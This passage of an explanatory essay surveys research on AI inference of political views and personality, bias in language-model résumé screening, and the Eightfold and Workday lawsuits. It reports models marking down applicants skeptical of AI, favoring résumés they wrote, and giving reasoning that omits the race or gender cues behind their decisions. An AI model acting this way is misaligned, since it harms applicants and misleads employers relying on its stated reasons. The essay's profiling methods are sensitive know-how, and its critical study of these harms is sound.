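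The label "non-political" is loose, at least for Reddit. GPT-4o sorted the forums by topic from their descriptions and put FOXNEWS under news, MarchAgainstNazis under society and climateskeptics under science. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier to remove text that looked political, and repeated the test on half of the users. The Reddit score fell from 0.799 to 0.722. Some of the original score thus came from political text in forums classed as non-political, but most of the advantage over chance remained.

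Lee and colleagues also trained older kinds of classifier on the same websites. On single non-political texts from Debate.org, the best of these scored 0.612, about the same as GPT-4o's 0.619. For a single text, then, GPT-4o mainly saves the work of labeling examples. It did clearly better when the researchers combined each user's texts.

### What two partisan camps leave out

Everyone in this experiment belonged to one of two political groups of equal size, and the model had to choose between them. A real applicant pool also includes moderates, people who vote for different parties at different elections, and people who don't vote. With the same prompt, the model would still have to assign each of them a party. It might report low confidence for such people, but the experiment didn't include any, so it couldn't test this.

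Many of the users were also unusually committed. The Reddit group had won votes from fellow partisans, and the Debate.org group argued in public as a hobby and chose to state a party. Such users probably leave clearer traces than people who follow politics only at election time. They also leave more traces, which may make their views easier to infer. When Lee and colleagues scored GPT-4o on a fifth of the data at a time, which apparently left it fewer texts per person, its Reddit score for non-political text fell from 0.799 to 0.689.

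The models may also have seen the Debate.org arguments in training, since the arguments date from 2007 to 2018 and are publicly available. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish between what a model infers from the text it is given and what it learned in training.

Both models date from 2024. Today's models are much stronger and would probably score higher on the same task if they did not refuse it. But even a stronger model could not answer correctly for a non-voter when a question offers only two answers and both are wrong.

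### Other countries and newer models

Staab and colleagues had used public posts. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, instead collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with the participants' answers about themselves. They removed messages in which people stated things such as their age, gender or religion, then asked Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open model, to infer these attributes from the rest.

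The model also guessed whether each of 212 Indian participants had supported the ruling party, the main opposition or another party in the 2024 general election. The F1 score, weighted by the size of each group, was 0.52 from ChatGPT histories, 0.46 from Google searches and 0.29 from the YouTube videos people had watched. These scores are not directly comparable with the American ones, which look much better, because the Indian task had three options and groups of unequal size. Still, vote choice and income were among the hardest attributes to infer.

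The study is more informative about who the model misreads. The model labeled 237 people as women and was right about 181 of them, a precision of 76 percent. The sample included 360 women, so recall was only 50 percent and F1 was 0.61. For men F1 was 0.84, a difference that the overall score of 0.76 does not show. In its explanations, the model often treated questions about programming or finance as signs that a person was a man. It put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group, sometimes because it treated an interest in modern software as a sign of youth. When it placed someone outside the four countries, it named the United States or Britain in 113 of 124 cases, often because the person wrote fluent English or had technical skills.

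These mistakes fall on the same kinds of people each time. Every employer that uses a model that mistakes a female engineer for a man will get the same wrong result. If a model infers political views from similar stereotypes, it will be wrong about people whose views are unusual for their hobbies or job.

Results are still uneven with newer models. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, and 67 percent of the model's inferences about where users lived received high scores, compared with 45 percent of those about family composition.

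A model may also infer politics without being asked to. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT accounts conservative or liberal opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, then asked questions on other subjects. ChatGPT used "economy" and "local" more often with the conservative persona, and "democracy" and "global" more often with the liberal one. The experiment did not test how accurately ChatGPT infers political views, because the opinions made the party obvious.

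### Personality from what people say

Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They measure these traits with questionnaires, so a program's prediction counts as accurate when it matches the person's own answers. Researchers report the match as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if the predicted and questionnaire scores have no linear relationship and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together.

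Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three models transcripts of interviews in which people described recent experiences. The models' scores correlated only weakly with people's questionnaire answers. The highest correlation was 0.25 for a whole trait (conscientiousness) and 0.27 for a single questionnaire item ("tends to be lazy"). The models also rated far too many people as highly agreeable or conscientious. Yet when the researchers ran a model three times on the same interviews, it gave almost the same trait scores each time, with perfect agreement for conscientiousness.

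Other researchers have had better results from prompting alone. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026) used spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. It found that models given no labeled examples ("zero-shot") produced scores that matched self-reports about as well as other people's ratings do, or better. Zhu and colleagues may have found a weaker match because answers to an interviewer could reveal less than a diary of passing thoughts. Their questionnaire also had only ten items, and a rough measure of personality lowers the correlation however good the model is.

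Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, used the same interviews and found that prompting the newer GPT-5 mini still worked poorly. They got much better results by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini, which meant training it further on interviews paired with questionnaire scores. In the better of two runs, the correlation reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness. Results for extraversion varied between runs, and openness was hard to predict by any method.

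The high figures need some caution because the test set was only a fifth of 518 people. The participants came from five studies of groups such as firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis and first-year students, and the interview questions differed between studies. A trained model could partly be learning how firefighters tend to rate themselves, which would not help it tell one firefighter from another. A model trained on far more data, over 3 million job interview transcripts, reached an average correlation of 0.37, according to *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026).

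*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* likewise found that zero-shot models did worst and that results improved with customization. A recruiter who types a question about an applicant into a chatbot is using the zero-shot method. The chatbot's stated confidence may also mislead the recruiter. 360info describes a study in which ChatGPT often reported high confidence in personality estimates based on too little text. In Lee and colleagues' test, however, GPT-4o's confidence was useful for inferring a person's party.

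### Personality from faces and video

Much research on personality in faces and video measures the impressions people make on observers. *First Impressions* (2018), a survey of the field, explains that researchers generally score programs that infer personality against the judgments of people who looked at the images. A program can therefore do very well by reproducing the observers' prejudices. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026) presents one such system and warns that its output reflects impressions rather than intrinsic personality and should not inform high-stakes decisions.

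*AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, by Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025), is the best-known study to go further. Guenzel and colleagues ran an algorithm on the LinkedIn photographs of about 97,000 graduates of American MBA programs and compared the resulting personality scores with the graduates' careers. The algorithm's developers had trained it on photographs of volunteers who also filled in a Big Five questionnaire, so it estimates self-reported personality. In the developers' own validation, the photo scores correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.14 to 0.36.

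Guenzel and colleagues ranked the graduates by how favorable the personality traits inferred from their photos were for pay. In their first job, men in the top fifth earned an estimated 8.4 percent more than men in the bottom fifth, and the gap for women was 11.8 percent. After controls for race, age, attractiveness, school and features of the photograph, the gaps were 4.3 percent for men and 4.7 percent for women. The pay gap between Black and White graduates was 3.5 percent for men and 7.3 percent for women. Photo scores also predicted how long people stayed in their first job. The researchers acknowledge that the vast majority of the variation in careers remained unexplained.

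Briefly's *AI face analysis used to predict MBA pay, researchers claim* reports that the paper behind the algorithm is one of about two dozen that critics have called "ML-laundered", meaning that machine learning makes a poor claim look scientific. That label alone does not discredit the study, but the study has more specific weaknesses. The pay figures are estimates, which the data company Revelio Labs calculates from details such as job title, employer, location and seniority. They can show that certain faces are more common in certain kinds of job, but not that one person earns more than a colleague in the same post. Which traits are favorable also depends on the outcome, as extraversion predicted higher pay but a lower-ranked school.

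A face can affect a career without revealing anything about personality. Guenzel and colleagues suggest three links between face and character: genes, hormones, and how others treat people because of their looks. If employers prefer certain faces, a score computed from faces will predict pay even when it is wrong about character. Controlling for attractiveness removes only part of this effect, since people also read competence and warmth into faces. An employer who adopted the score would then automate the existing preference for certain faces.

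Guenzel and colleagues say they don't advocate using the method in hiring. They object that it judges people by features they can hardly change, and that someone who works to become more conscientious gets no credit if their face stays the same. Commercial interest predates their study. According to their slides, HireVue once said its video assessments gave "excellent insight" into personality traits, among other attributes.

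### From a correlation to a decision

A correlation *r* between photo scores and questionnaire scores is easier to picture as the chance that the program puts one person on the correct side of the average. If the two scores have a joint normal distribution, in which each follows a bell curve, that chance is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, compared with 1/2 for a coin toss.

| Source of the personality score | Correlation with the person's own answers | Correct side of the average |
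|---|---|---|
| Photograph, validation cited by Guenzel and colleagues | 0.14 to 0.36 | 54% to 62% |
| Interview, prompted model, Zhu and colleagues (2025) | up to 0.25 | up to 58% |
| Ratings by peers, such as co-workers, cited by Guenzel and colleagues | 0.30 to 0.41 | 60% to 63% |
| Interview, fine-tuned model, best trait and run, Zhu and colleagues (2026) | 0.72 | 75% |

A photo score can therefore show a difference in average pay between two groups of thousands of people and still be wrong about roughly four in ten individuals. The experiments give good evidence that traces correlate with traits across groups, even for faces. They also support classifying individuals by party, but only committed partisans who have written a lot. Classifying an individual's personality from a prompt or a photograph works poorly, and the better results from fine-tuned models need to be repeated on new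 groups of people.

None of these studies shows that a classification is good enough to act on. That depends partly on whether the trait predicts conduct and partly on how common the trait is. When a trait is rare, most flags can be wrong even if the model is fairly accurate.

Employers routinely rely on references from co-workers, who have watched the applicant work and can describe what happened. The employer can also ask a follow-up question or call someone else. A photograph adds no information about anything the applicant has done, though defenders of photo scores can point out that the better ones agree with people's self-descriptions about as well as their co-workers do.

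## Experiments on whether scores predict conduct and penalize opinions

A personality score that matches how someone describes themselves may still predict their conduct at work poorly. The longest record of evidence on this question comes from integrity tests, questionnaires that employers use to identify applicants likely to steal, skip shifts or break rules. Overt tests contain direct questions about attitudes to dishonesty, while personality-based tests use less obvious questions to measure traits such as reliability. Applicants know they are taking a test, unlike people whom software scores from their posts.

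### What integrity tests predict

Researchers express how well a test predicts conduct as a validity coefficient, the correlation between people's scores and a measure of their behavior. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for jobs, that 100 of them would get into disciplinary trouble, and that the employer rejects the 200 with the lowest scores. If scores and conduct have a joint normal distribution, the results are roughly these:

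| Validity | Rejected, would have caused trouble | Rejected, would not have |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no better than a lottery) | 20 | 180 |
| 0.15 | 28 | 172 |
| 0.42 | 45 | 155 |
| 1 (perfect) | 100 | 100 |

Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992) present the favorable case for these tests in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, a report for the US military's personnel security research center. They pooled 665 coefficients covering 576,464 data points and estimated a validity of 0.41 for predicting supervisors' ratings of job performance. The tests also predicted misconduct, and they predicted disruptive behavior in general better than theft alone. The work appeared in a journal in 1993 as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*.

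Much of the data on integrity tests came from the companies that sell them, which have little reason to publicize a study that failed. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, therefore used only studies that met professional standards. They found 104, about half of them written by test publishers. Validity for misconduct was 0.42 when people reported their own behavior, but 0.11 when others reported it and 0.15 when it was measured from employee records.

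Which of these figures to believe depends on how far one trusts people's admissions of misconduct. Someone who is frank about their attitude to stealing will probably also be frank about having stolen, which makes the test look better than it is. Records make it look worse than it is because, as Ones and colleagues had pointed out, employers don't catch every thief. The true figure for misconduct may lie in between.

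The argument continued in the same journal. In *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012) objected that their critics had used a partial database and counted scales that weren't integrity tests. Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012), presenting the test publishers' perspective, took the new results as confirmation that the tests are meaningfully related to misconduct. The critics replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30 percent of the 1993 studies they could obtain met their criteria. The estimate of 0.41 therefore rests mostly on work that outsiders either couldn't get or wouldn't have accepted, though this doesn't prove those studies wrong.

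Software that infers a score from someone's words adds another source of error. Ones and colleagues suspected that personality-based tests mainly measure conscientiousness. In the first interview study by Zhu and colleagues, the best prompted model's conscientiousness scores had a correlation of only 0.25 with people's own answers. If such a score is related to conduct only through that trait, its correlation with conduct would be 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.04. A transcript can also contain direct evidence of conduct, such as an admission of theft, but the employer can judge that without a personality score.

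### One person, two scores

If a score changes when the person hasn't, it is partly measuring something else. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022), by Rhea and colleagues, tested two products that scored personality for use in hiring. Humantic AI named Apple and McKinsey among its users, and Crystal claimed that 90 percent of Fortune 500 companies used its products, though neither company separated hiring from other uses such as sales. The vendors treated a résumé and a LinkedIn profile as interchangeable, but both products gave the same applicant substantially different personality scores depending on which one they received. Crystal also frequently gave the same résumé different scores as a PDF and as plain text.

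Inconsistent scores limit how well a test can predict outcomes. In classical test theory, if two equivalent versions of a test correlate at 0.5, neither version's correlation with any outcome can exceed √0.5, or about 0.71. A score within that limit could still be useful, but any score difference caused by file format is unrelated to a person's character. The audit describes the two products as they were in 2022, and both may have changed since.

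Newer audits mostly test general language models that rate whole résumés. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that models react to changes in presentation that don't affect the applicant's competence. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* reports that models also prefer résumés they generated themselves, even after controls for content quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

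Models can also miss changes that should matter. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), real differences in qualifications affected models' yes-or-no shortlisting decisions much less than their scores out of 100. A yes-or-no screener can therefore look stable because it responds too little to applicants' qualifications.

### How people treat applicants from the other party

The second question is whether raters mark people down for their views, and human employers' treatment of applicants provides a baseline. In an experiment published in 2015, Karen Gift and Thomas Gift sent 1,200 fictitious résumés, some with partisan cues, to employers in two American counties, one very conservative and one very liberal. Employers called back 13 percent of the applicants, according to Science 2.0's *Job Hunting?*. Applicants from the locally unpopular party received fewer callbacks than those whose résumés showed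 no party, while applicants from the popular party received no more.

The evidence is only suggestive. The researchers used a one-tailed test, which makes it easier for a difference in the expected direction to count as significant. The Polarization Research Lab notes that the researchers chose which jobs to apply for and did not publish their data, and it has called for studies in a wider range of places.

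In *Partisan Discrimination in Hiring* (2025), Abel, Robbett and Stone asked participants to act as employers and set the highest wage they would offer each candidate. Both Democrats and Republicans favored their own side, and candidates from the other party faced a wage penalty of 7.5 percent. The penalty was similar whether the task tested competence or willingness to work without shirking. Participants knew only each candidate's demographic details, education and party, so party probably counted for more than it would if they had seen a full résumé.

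### How language models treat a party label

Few experiments have tested language models with political markers. Veldanda and colleagues (2023) documented bias by political affiliation, and *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) compares models directly with people. In the 2026 study, 548 Americans each rated eight short profiles of job applicants from 1 ("not at all likely to hire") to 5 ("certain to hire"). The profiles gave the position, gender, race, education and party registration. Eleven open models rated all 192 possible profiles many times.

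The table shows the change in rating on that five-point scale. The baseline is an independent voter, except in the last column, where it is someone with no degree. The table covers the six models post-trained to follow instructions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| Rater | Democrat | Republican | College degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 548 Americans | −0.04 | −0.11* | 1.09* |
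| Mistral 7B | −0.10* | −0.22* | 1.05* |
| Llama 8B | −0.02 | −0.13* | 1.82* |
| Qwen 8B | −0.43* | −0.55* | 1.22* |
| Qwen 14B | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.93* |
| Qwen 32B | 0.05 | 0.09* | 0.78* |
| Llama 70B | −0.03 | −0.04 | 1.08* |

Only the three smallest of the six models penalized Republicans. Qwen 8B penalized both parties heavily, so its scores mostly reflected whether an applicant had declared a party at all. Its penalty for Republicans is given as 0.44 in the paper's text, not 0.55. For most of the models, party affected scores far less than a degree did. Six models are too few to establish that greater size removes the penalty, and the experiment included none of the leading commercial models.

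The small human average may be misleading because Weeber and colleagues didn't analyze their respondents by background. If Democrats and Republicans each favored their own side, as Abel and colleagues found, their preferences would largely cancel out. The preference of a single widely used model would not.

### Marked down for doubting AI

The clearest evidence of a penalty for an opinion concerns opinions about AI. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write four versions of the opening paragraph of each of 566 real résumés that didn't mention AI. One version expressed trust in AI, one was skeptical and stressed checking its output and leaving decisions to people, one mentioned using AI without taking a side, and one didn't mention it. The qualifications stayed the same. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude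 4.5 Sonnet, then chose between pairs of versions of the same résumé.

The skeptical version lost to every alternative in every model. Each matchup's score was the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. The skeptical version lost to the neutral one by 16 to 81 points and to the version that didn't mention AI by 6 to 62. Open enthusiasm helped less reliably. The trusting version beat the neutral one by 37 points with GPT-4o but lost to it by 34 with Gemini 3 Flash.

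Part of this may be a judgment about skill, since someone who readily works with AI could be more productive in some jobs. But that can't explain why someone who says nothing about AI would be chosen over someone who promises to check its work. The forced choice between near-identical résumés also magnifies small preferences. When Mao and colleagues compared candidates with different qualifications, opinion had a limited effect relative to those differences. It would matter most near a cutoff, where many applicants are about equally good.

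### What tests of race and gender suggest

Experiments on union membership or activism are harder to find, so the nearest large body of evidence concerns race and gender. Those studies differ on which groups models favor. Nghiem and colleagues (2024) and Wilson and Caliskan (2024) both found that models favored profiles associated with White people over those associated with Black people. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tested 29 models and found an advantage for women and Black candidates and a penalty for disabled candidates.

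Weeber and colleagues suggest that post-training taught models to respond favorably to explicit labels such as "trans" without removing the underlying stereotypes. The same models still showed stereotypes in tests that used the labels less directly. This account fits the finding in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) that models inferring identity from wording recommended lower salaries for non-White applicants. It fits less well with *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), which found that models also favored applicants who merely listed a historically Black college.

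Developers have worked hard to reduce racial and gender bias, but models still penalize disabled applicants, perhaps because disability gets less attention in training. Union activity and minority political views may get even less, so models may penalize these too. Passing a test for racial bias therefore offers little assurance that a model will treat a shop steward fairly.

Religion is a partial exception to the lack of tests. *MIRAGE* (2026) includes a hiring task designed to detect anti-Muslim bias. It uses a CV for which scores of 3 and 4 out of 5 are equally defensible. A model that repeatedly gives one group the lower score is biased, but no applicant could prove this from her own score alone.

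### How an opinion gets in without anyone asking

When an employer asks for "culture fit", the model has to interpret the term, so politics can affect the score even if the employer never asks about politics. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, models often justified rejecting the skeptic by calling the other candidate more "efficient" or "strategic", or a better match for modern workflows. A manager reading these ordinary business reasons would have no cause to suspect that the candidates differed only in an opinion.

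A score for "professionalism" can work the same way by judging tone. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gave models confident and hedged versions of interview answers, and the models penalized the hedged ones. *Invisible Filters* (2025) found that models rated transcripts of Indian interviews below British ones on all four measures, although differences between the interviews may explain some of that gap. If supporters of a cause tend to write in a recognizable style, a score for tone could penalize them too, but neither experiment tested this.

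A sign of an applicant's political party might distort a model's rating of their loyalty. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) asked models to predict how Democrats and Republicans would answer surveys, including questions about how much they value loyalty to a group. Most of the models exaggerated the differences between the parties more than people did. If a model guessed an applicant's party and applied the stereotype, its loyalty rating would depend more on the party than on the applicant.

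In tests by Karvonen and Marks, models given short prompts and an instruction not to discriminate showed almost no racial or gender bias in hiring decisions. Adding a company's name, location and description of its culture, or telling the model to accept only the top 10 percent, produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favor of Black and female applicants. The gap remained after the researchers deleted the language about diversity from one company's description, so that language wasn't the only cause. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and found that the model's written reasoning never mentioned either.

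### What deleting the marker fixes

Removing "volunteer, Republican campaign" from a résumé keeps a model from reacting to the applicant's politics only if nothing else in the résumé hints at them, and often something else does. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) created 4,100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups. Models identified ethnicity almost perfectly, with F1 scores from 0.93 to nearly 1. Deleting the languages reduced Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.97 to 0.13, because they had provided nearly all the information about ethnicity. Gender was harder to hide. With only languages listed, the model's F1 for gender was 0.47, about what guessing would give, but it rose to 0.77 with activities, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

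Like gender, political affiliation is probably revealed by many weak clues rather than one strong one, since GPT-4o could often infer a person's party from posts that weren't about politics. Deleting every clue from a résumé would also delete evidence of ability. Someone who ran a campaign office has managed people and money, and deleting that job would leave an unexplained gap.

The clues affected outcomes only moderately in Tan and colleagues' test. Across 18 models, the gap between the best- and worst-treated groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points. Chinese men usually ranked at the top and Malay and Indian women near the bottom. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably narrow the gap, and on average widened it slightly.

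A more thorough fix changes the model's internal calculations. Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, over texts about each of two groups. The difference between the averages gives a direction *u* that represents, say, race. They then replaced each activation *v* with

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

where *u* has length 1 and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. Every applicant then has the same neutral value along that direction. The remaining bias was always below 2.5 percent, and the method also worked when a college was the only clue. It requires access to the model's internals, which an employer who rents a commercial model doesn't have, and the researchers tried it only for race and gender. For attitudes to AI, Mao and colleagues reduced the bias with a prompt that made the model assess merit separately from attitude.

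### The case for automated selection

Defenders of screening can point out that nobody can edit a manager's activations, and can cite evidence that fixed procedures choose better workers than managers do. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15 percent longer. Managers who more often overruled its ratings made worse hires, so their exceptions seem to have reflected bias or poor judgment more than knowledge the test didn't capture.

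In a 2013 meta-analysis, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues compared experts' overall judgments of applicants with a fixed formula that combined the same information. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with job performance, compared with 0.28 for the experts' judgments. People notice useful things about applicants but weigh them inconsistently.

Automation can also improve the collection of information. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers and 17 percent more workers still in the job after a month. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, so the result supports automated interviewing more than automated rejection.

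These results are a serious argument against leaving selection to intuition, but they don't support scoring people's character from traces of their behavior. *Discretion in Hiring* studied a test that mixed skills with personality, so we can't credit the benefit to either alone, and it mainly measured how long people stayed in the job. Kuncel and colleagues studied how to combine information that employers already had. The voice agent asked applicants about the job.

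The advantage of structure doesn't depend on software either. According to Master-HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates*, Paul Sackett and colleagues found in 2021 that earlier research had substantially overestimated the validity of many selection methods. Hudson Solutions' *The value of assessment tools in personnel selection* attributes this to the usual statistical corrections for imperfect data, which raise the observed correlations. Sackett and colleagues' revised estimates are 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same job-related questions, 0.31 for integrity tests and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. On these figures, an employer who now relies on unstructured interviews would gain more from structured ones than from an integrity test.

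## Hiring systems in use: what lawsuits and audits show

Experiments show how a model treats a résumé, but not what employers do with its scores. Most of the public evidence on that comes from lawsuits and legally required audits. Statements in court papers vary in how much they prove. A complaint contains only what the plaintiffs allege. A judge who refuses to dismiss a claim has assumed that the allegations are true and decided only that they could amount to a violation. Evidence begins to appear in discovery, when each side must hand over documents and data, but much of it stays confidential.

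As of early December 2026, neither of the two leading American cases has produced a finding that the software harmed anyone. Even a verdict would not show how often quiet exclusion happens, because people sue only if they suspect a score affected them. Lawsuits therefore leave out everyone who never suspected this and include some people who suspected it wrongly.

### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

Erin Kistler has a degree in computer science and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal, through a web page whose address included Eightfold's name. She got no interview. The next month she and Sruti Bhaumik, a project manager, sued Eightfold in a California court on behalf of applicants like themselves.

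In Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), their lawyers reconstruct Eightfold's scoring from its marketing, a patent and an engineer's blog post. The software compares the skills in a résumé with those the job requires. It then calculates further features, such as the candidate's likely future job titles, how closely her past employers resemble the hiring company in "look and feel", and how likely she is to join such a company. It also compares her with high performers in the role and with the hiring manager. A model combines these into a Match Score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, and ranks candidates by "likelihood of success".

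Eightfold trained the model on tens of millions of past candidate-job pairings. According to its marketing, the outcomes in the training data include who was interviewed, offered a job or hired. If those are the main outcomes, "success" largely means being someone employers tended to pick, which is little evidence of how well the person would have done the work.

The plaintiffs' most disputed allegation is that Eightfold collects outside data, including social media profiles, location data and records of internet activity. They allege this about Kistler herself only "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something a client believes but can't yet prove. Their claim about professional sources has firmer support, because Eightfold's privacy policy names LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow. The policy also mentions inferences about applicants' attitudes, predispositions and intelligence,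 but this wording closely follows a definition in California's privacy statute, so it may be a lawyer's precaution more than a description of the product.

The platform labels applicants as a "team player" or an "introvert" before a person reads the application, according to *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Akin Gump. An applicant would struggle to disprove either label even if she saw it. Kistler says nobody gave her a copy of her report or a chance to correct it. "I think I deserve to know what's being collected about me," she told the New York Times, as quoted in the National Law Review.

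The plaintiffs argue that a Match Score is a "consumer report" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that lets people see and dispute reports that companies compile about them for employers. According to the National Law Review, they therefore need to prove only that Eightfold compiled such reports without following the required procedures, not that the algorithm was biased. The case is unusually relevant to quiet exclusion because a right to see the report would help anyone who has one, including someone marked down as an introvert, to whom discrimination law offers little.

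Eightfold denies the allegations. According to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*, the company told reporters that it does not "scrape social media and the like" and that it works with data that candidates share intentionally or customers provide. In its motion to dismiss, covered in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), it argued that it makes software for employers' internal use and that the law does not apply to such software. Jon Polenberg, a lawyer, similarly argues in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) that extending a decades-old law to developers is a job for legislators.

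The two accounts of the data conflict less than they seem to. A company can take nothing from Facebook and still add a programmer's GitHub record to her file, and data "provided by our customers" can include information the applicant has never seen. How the law should classify Eightfold is a harder question. If it only analyzes an employer's own files, it looks like a maker of spreadsheet software, but if it adds outside information and evaluates people for a fee, it looks more like a background check company.

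The case has since moved to federal court. In the latest reported filing, a July 2026 brief, Eightfold again denied compiling dossiers from third-party sources (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). The court has apparently not yet decided whether the 1970 law applies.

### Mobley v. Workday

The older case has advanced further in court. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says employers using its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He alleges disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

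Workday replied that it only sells software and that its customers do the hiring. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that Workday could still be the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. The agent theory matters especially for shared rejection, because an applicant can challenge the one company behind many refusals without suing every employer.

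According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge thought automatic rejection was plausible because of the number of rejections and their timing. Some emails arrived outside business hours and within an hour of the application. This was enough to let the case proceed, but it is weak proof. If one application in 50 normally leads to an interview, and the outcomes are independent, an ordinary applicant has a 13 percent chance of getting no interviews from 100 applications. If the rate is one in 20, the chance is 0.6 percent. A rejection in the middle of the night is good evidence of automation, but the cause could be a simple rule, such as one that rejects applicants who lack a license.

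In May 2025 the judge preliminarily certified a collective on the age claim, which let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over and invite them to join. More than 15,000 have done so. Because the certification is preliminary, Workday can ask the court to dissolve the collective once discovery has produced evidence. The judge later extended the collective to people scored by HiredScore, a product from a company Workday had acquired.

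Two rulings in 2026 changed which claims remain. Heather Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* sums up the March order as "not much, carry on". Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* covers the June order.

| Ruling | Claims that survived | Claims that fell |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Disparate impact by race, age and disability, with Workday as an agent | Intentional discrimination; Workday as an employment agency |
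| March 2026 | Applicants' disparate impact claims under the federal age law | California-law claims and Jill Hughes's disability claim, both with permission to try again |
| June 2026 | California-law claims; Hughes's disability claim | FaithLinh Rowe's claim of bias against Asian Americans; a theory based on Workday's hiring of its own staff |

The court rejected some claims in June because the plaintiffs had added them without permission, so the ruling is not evidence about their merit. The California claims survived because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state, which could allow applicants who live elsewhere to sue under California law. Hughes alleges that hiring algorithms can screen people out based on proxies for illness, such as medical leave or a pattern of absence that fits treatment and recovery.

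In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The age-law question could matter a good deal because the federal government has lost interest in enforcing this kind of claim. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had backed Mobley, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered it to stop using the disparate impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

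### What discovery has and has not revealed

Three years of litigation have produced little public information about the scores. Law360 reported that a judge ruled in June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data. The ruling lets the company withhold the evidence most likely to show whether the scores are biased, though companies would probably test less if plaintiffs could always demand the results.

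Applicants can't even easily find out whether an employer used the software's AI features. Workday objected to giving the plaintiffs a list of its customers, saying this would harm the customers and its own competitive position. According to HR Dive, the judge instead had Workday send an outside administrator a list of employers that had switched on the AI features, and the administrator would check whether each person was eligible to join the lawsuit.

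Workday now uses this uncertainty in its defense. On November 10, 2026, it asked the judge to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday argues in its filings, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), that there is "no evidence" that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It also argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

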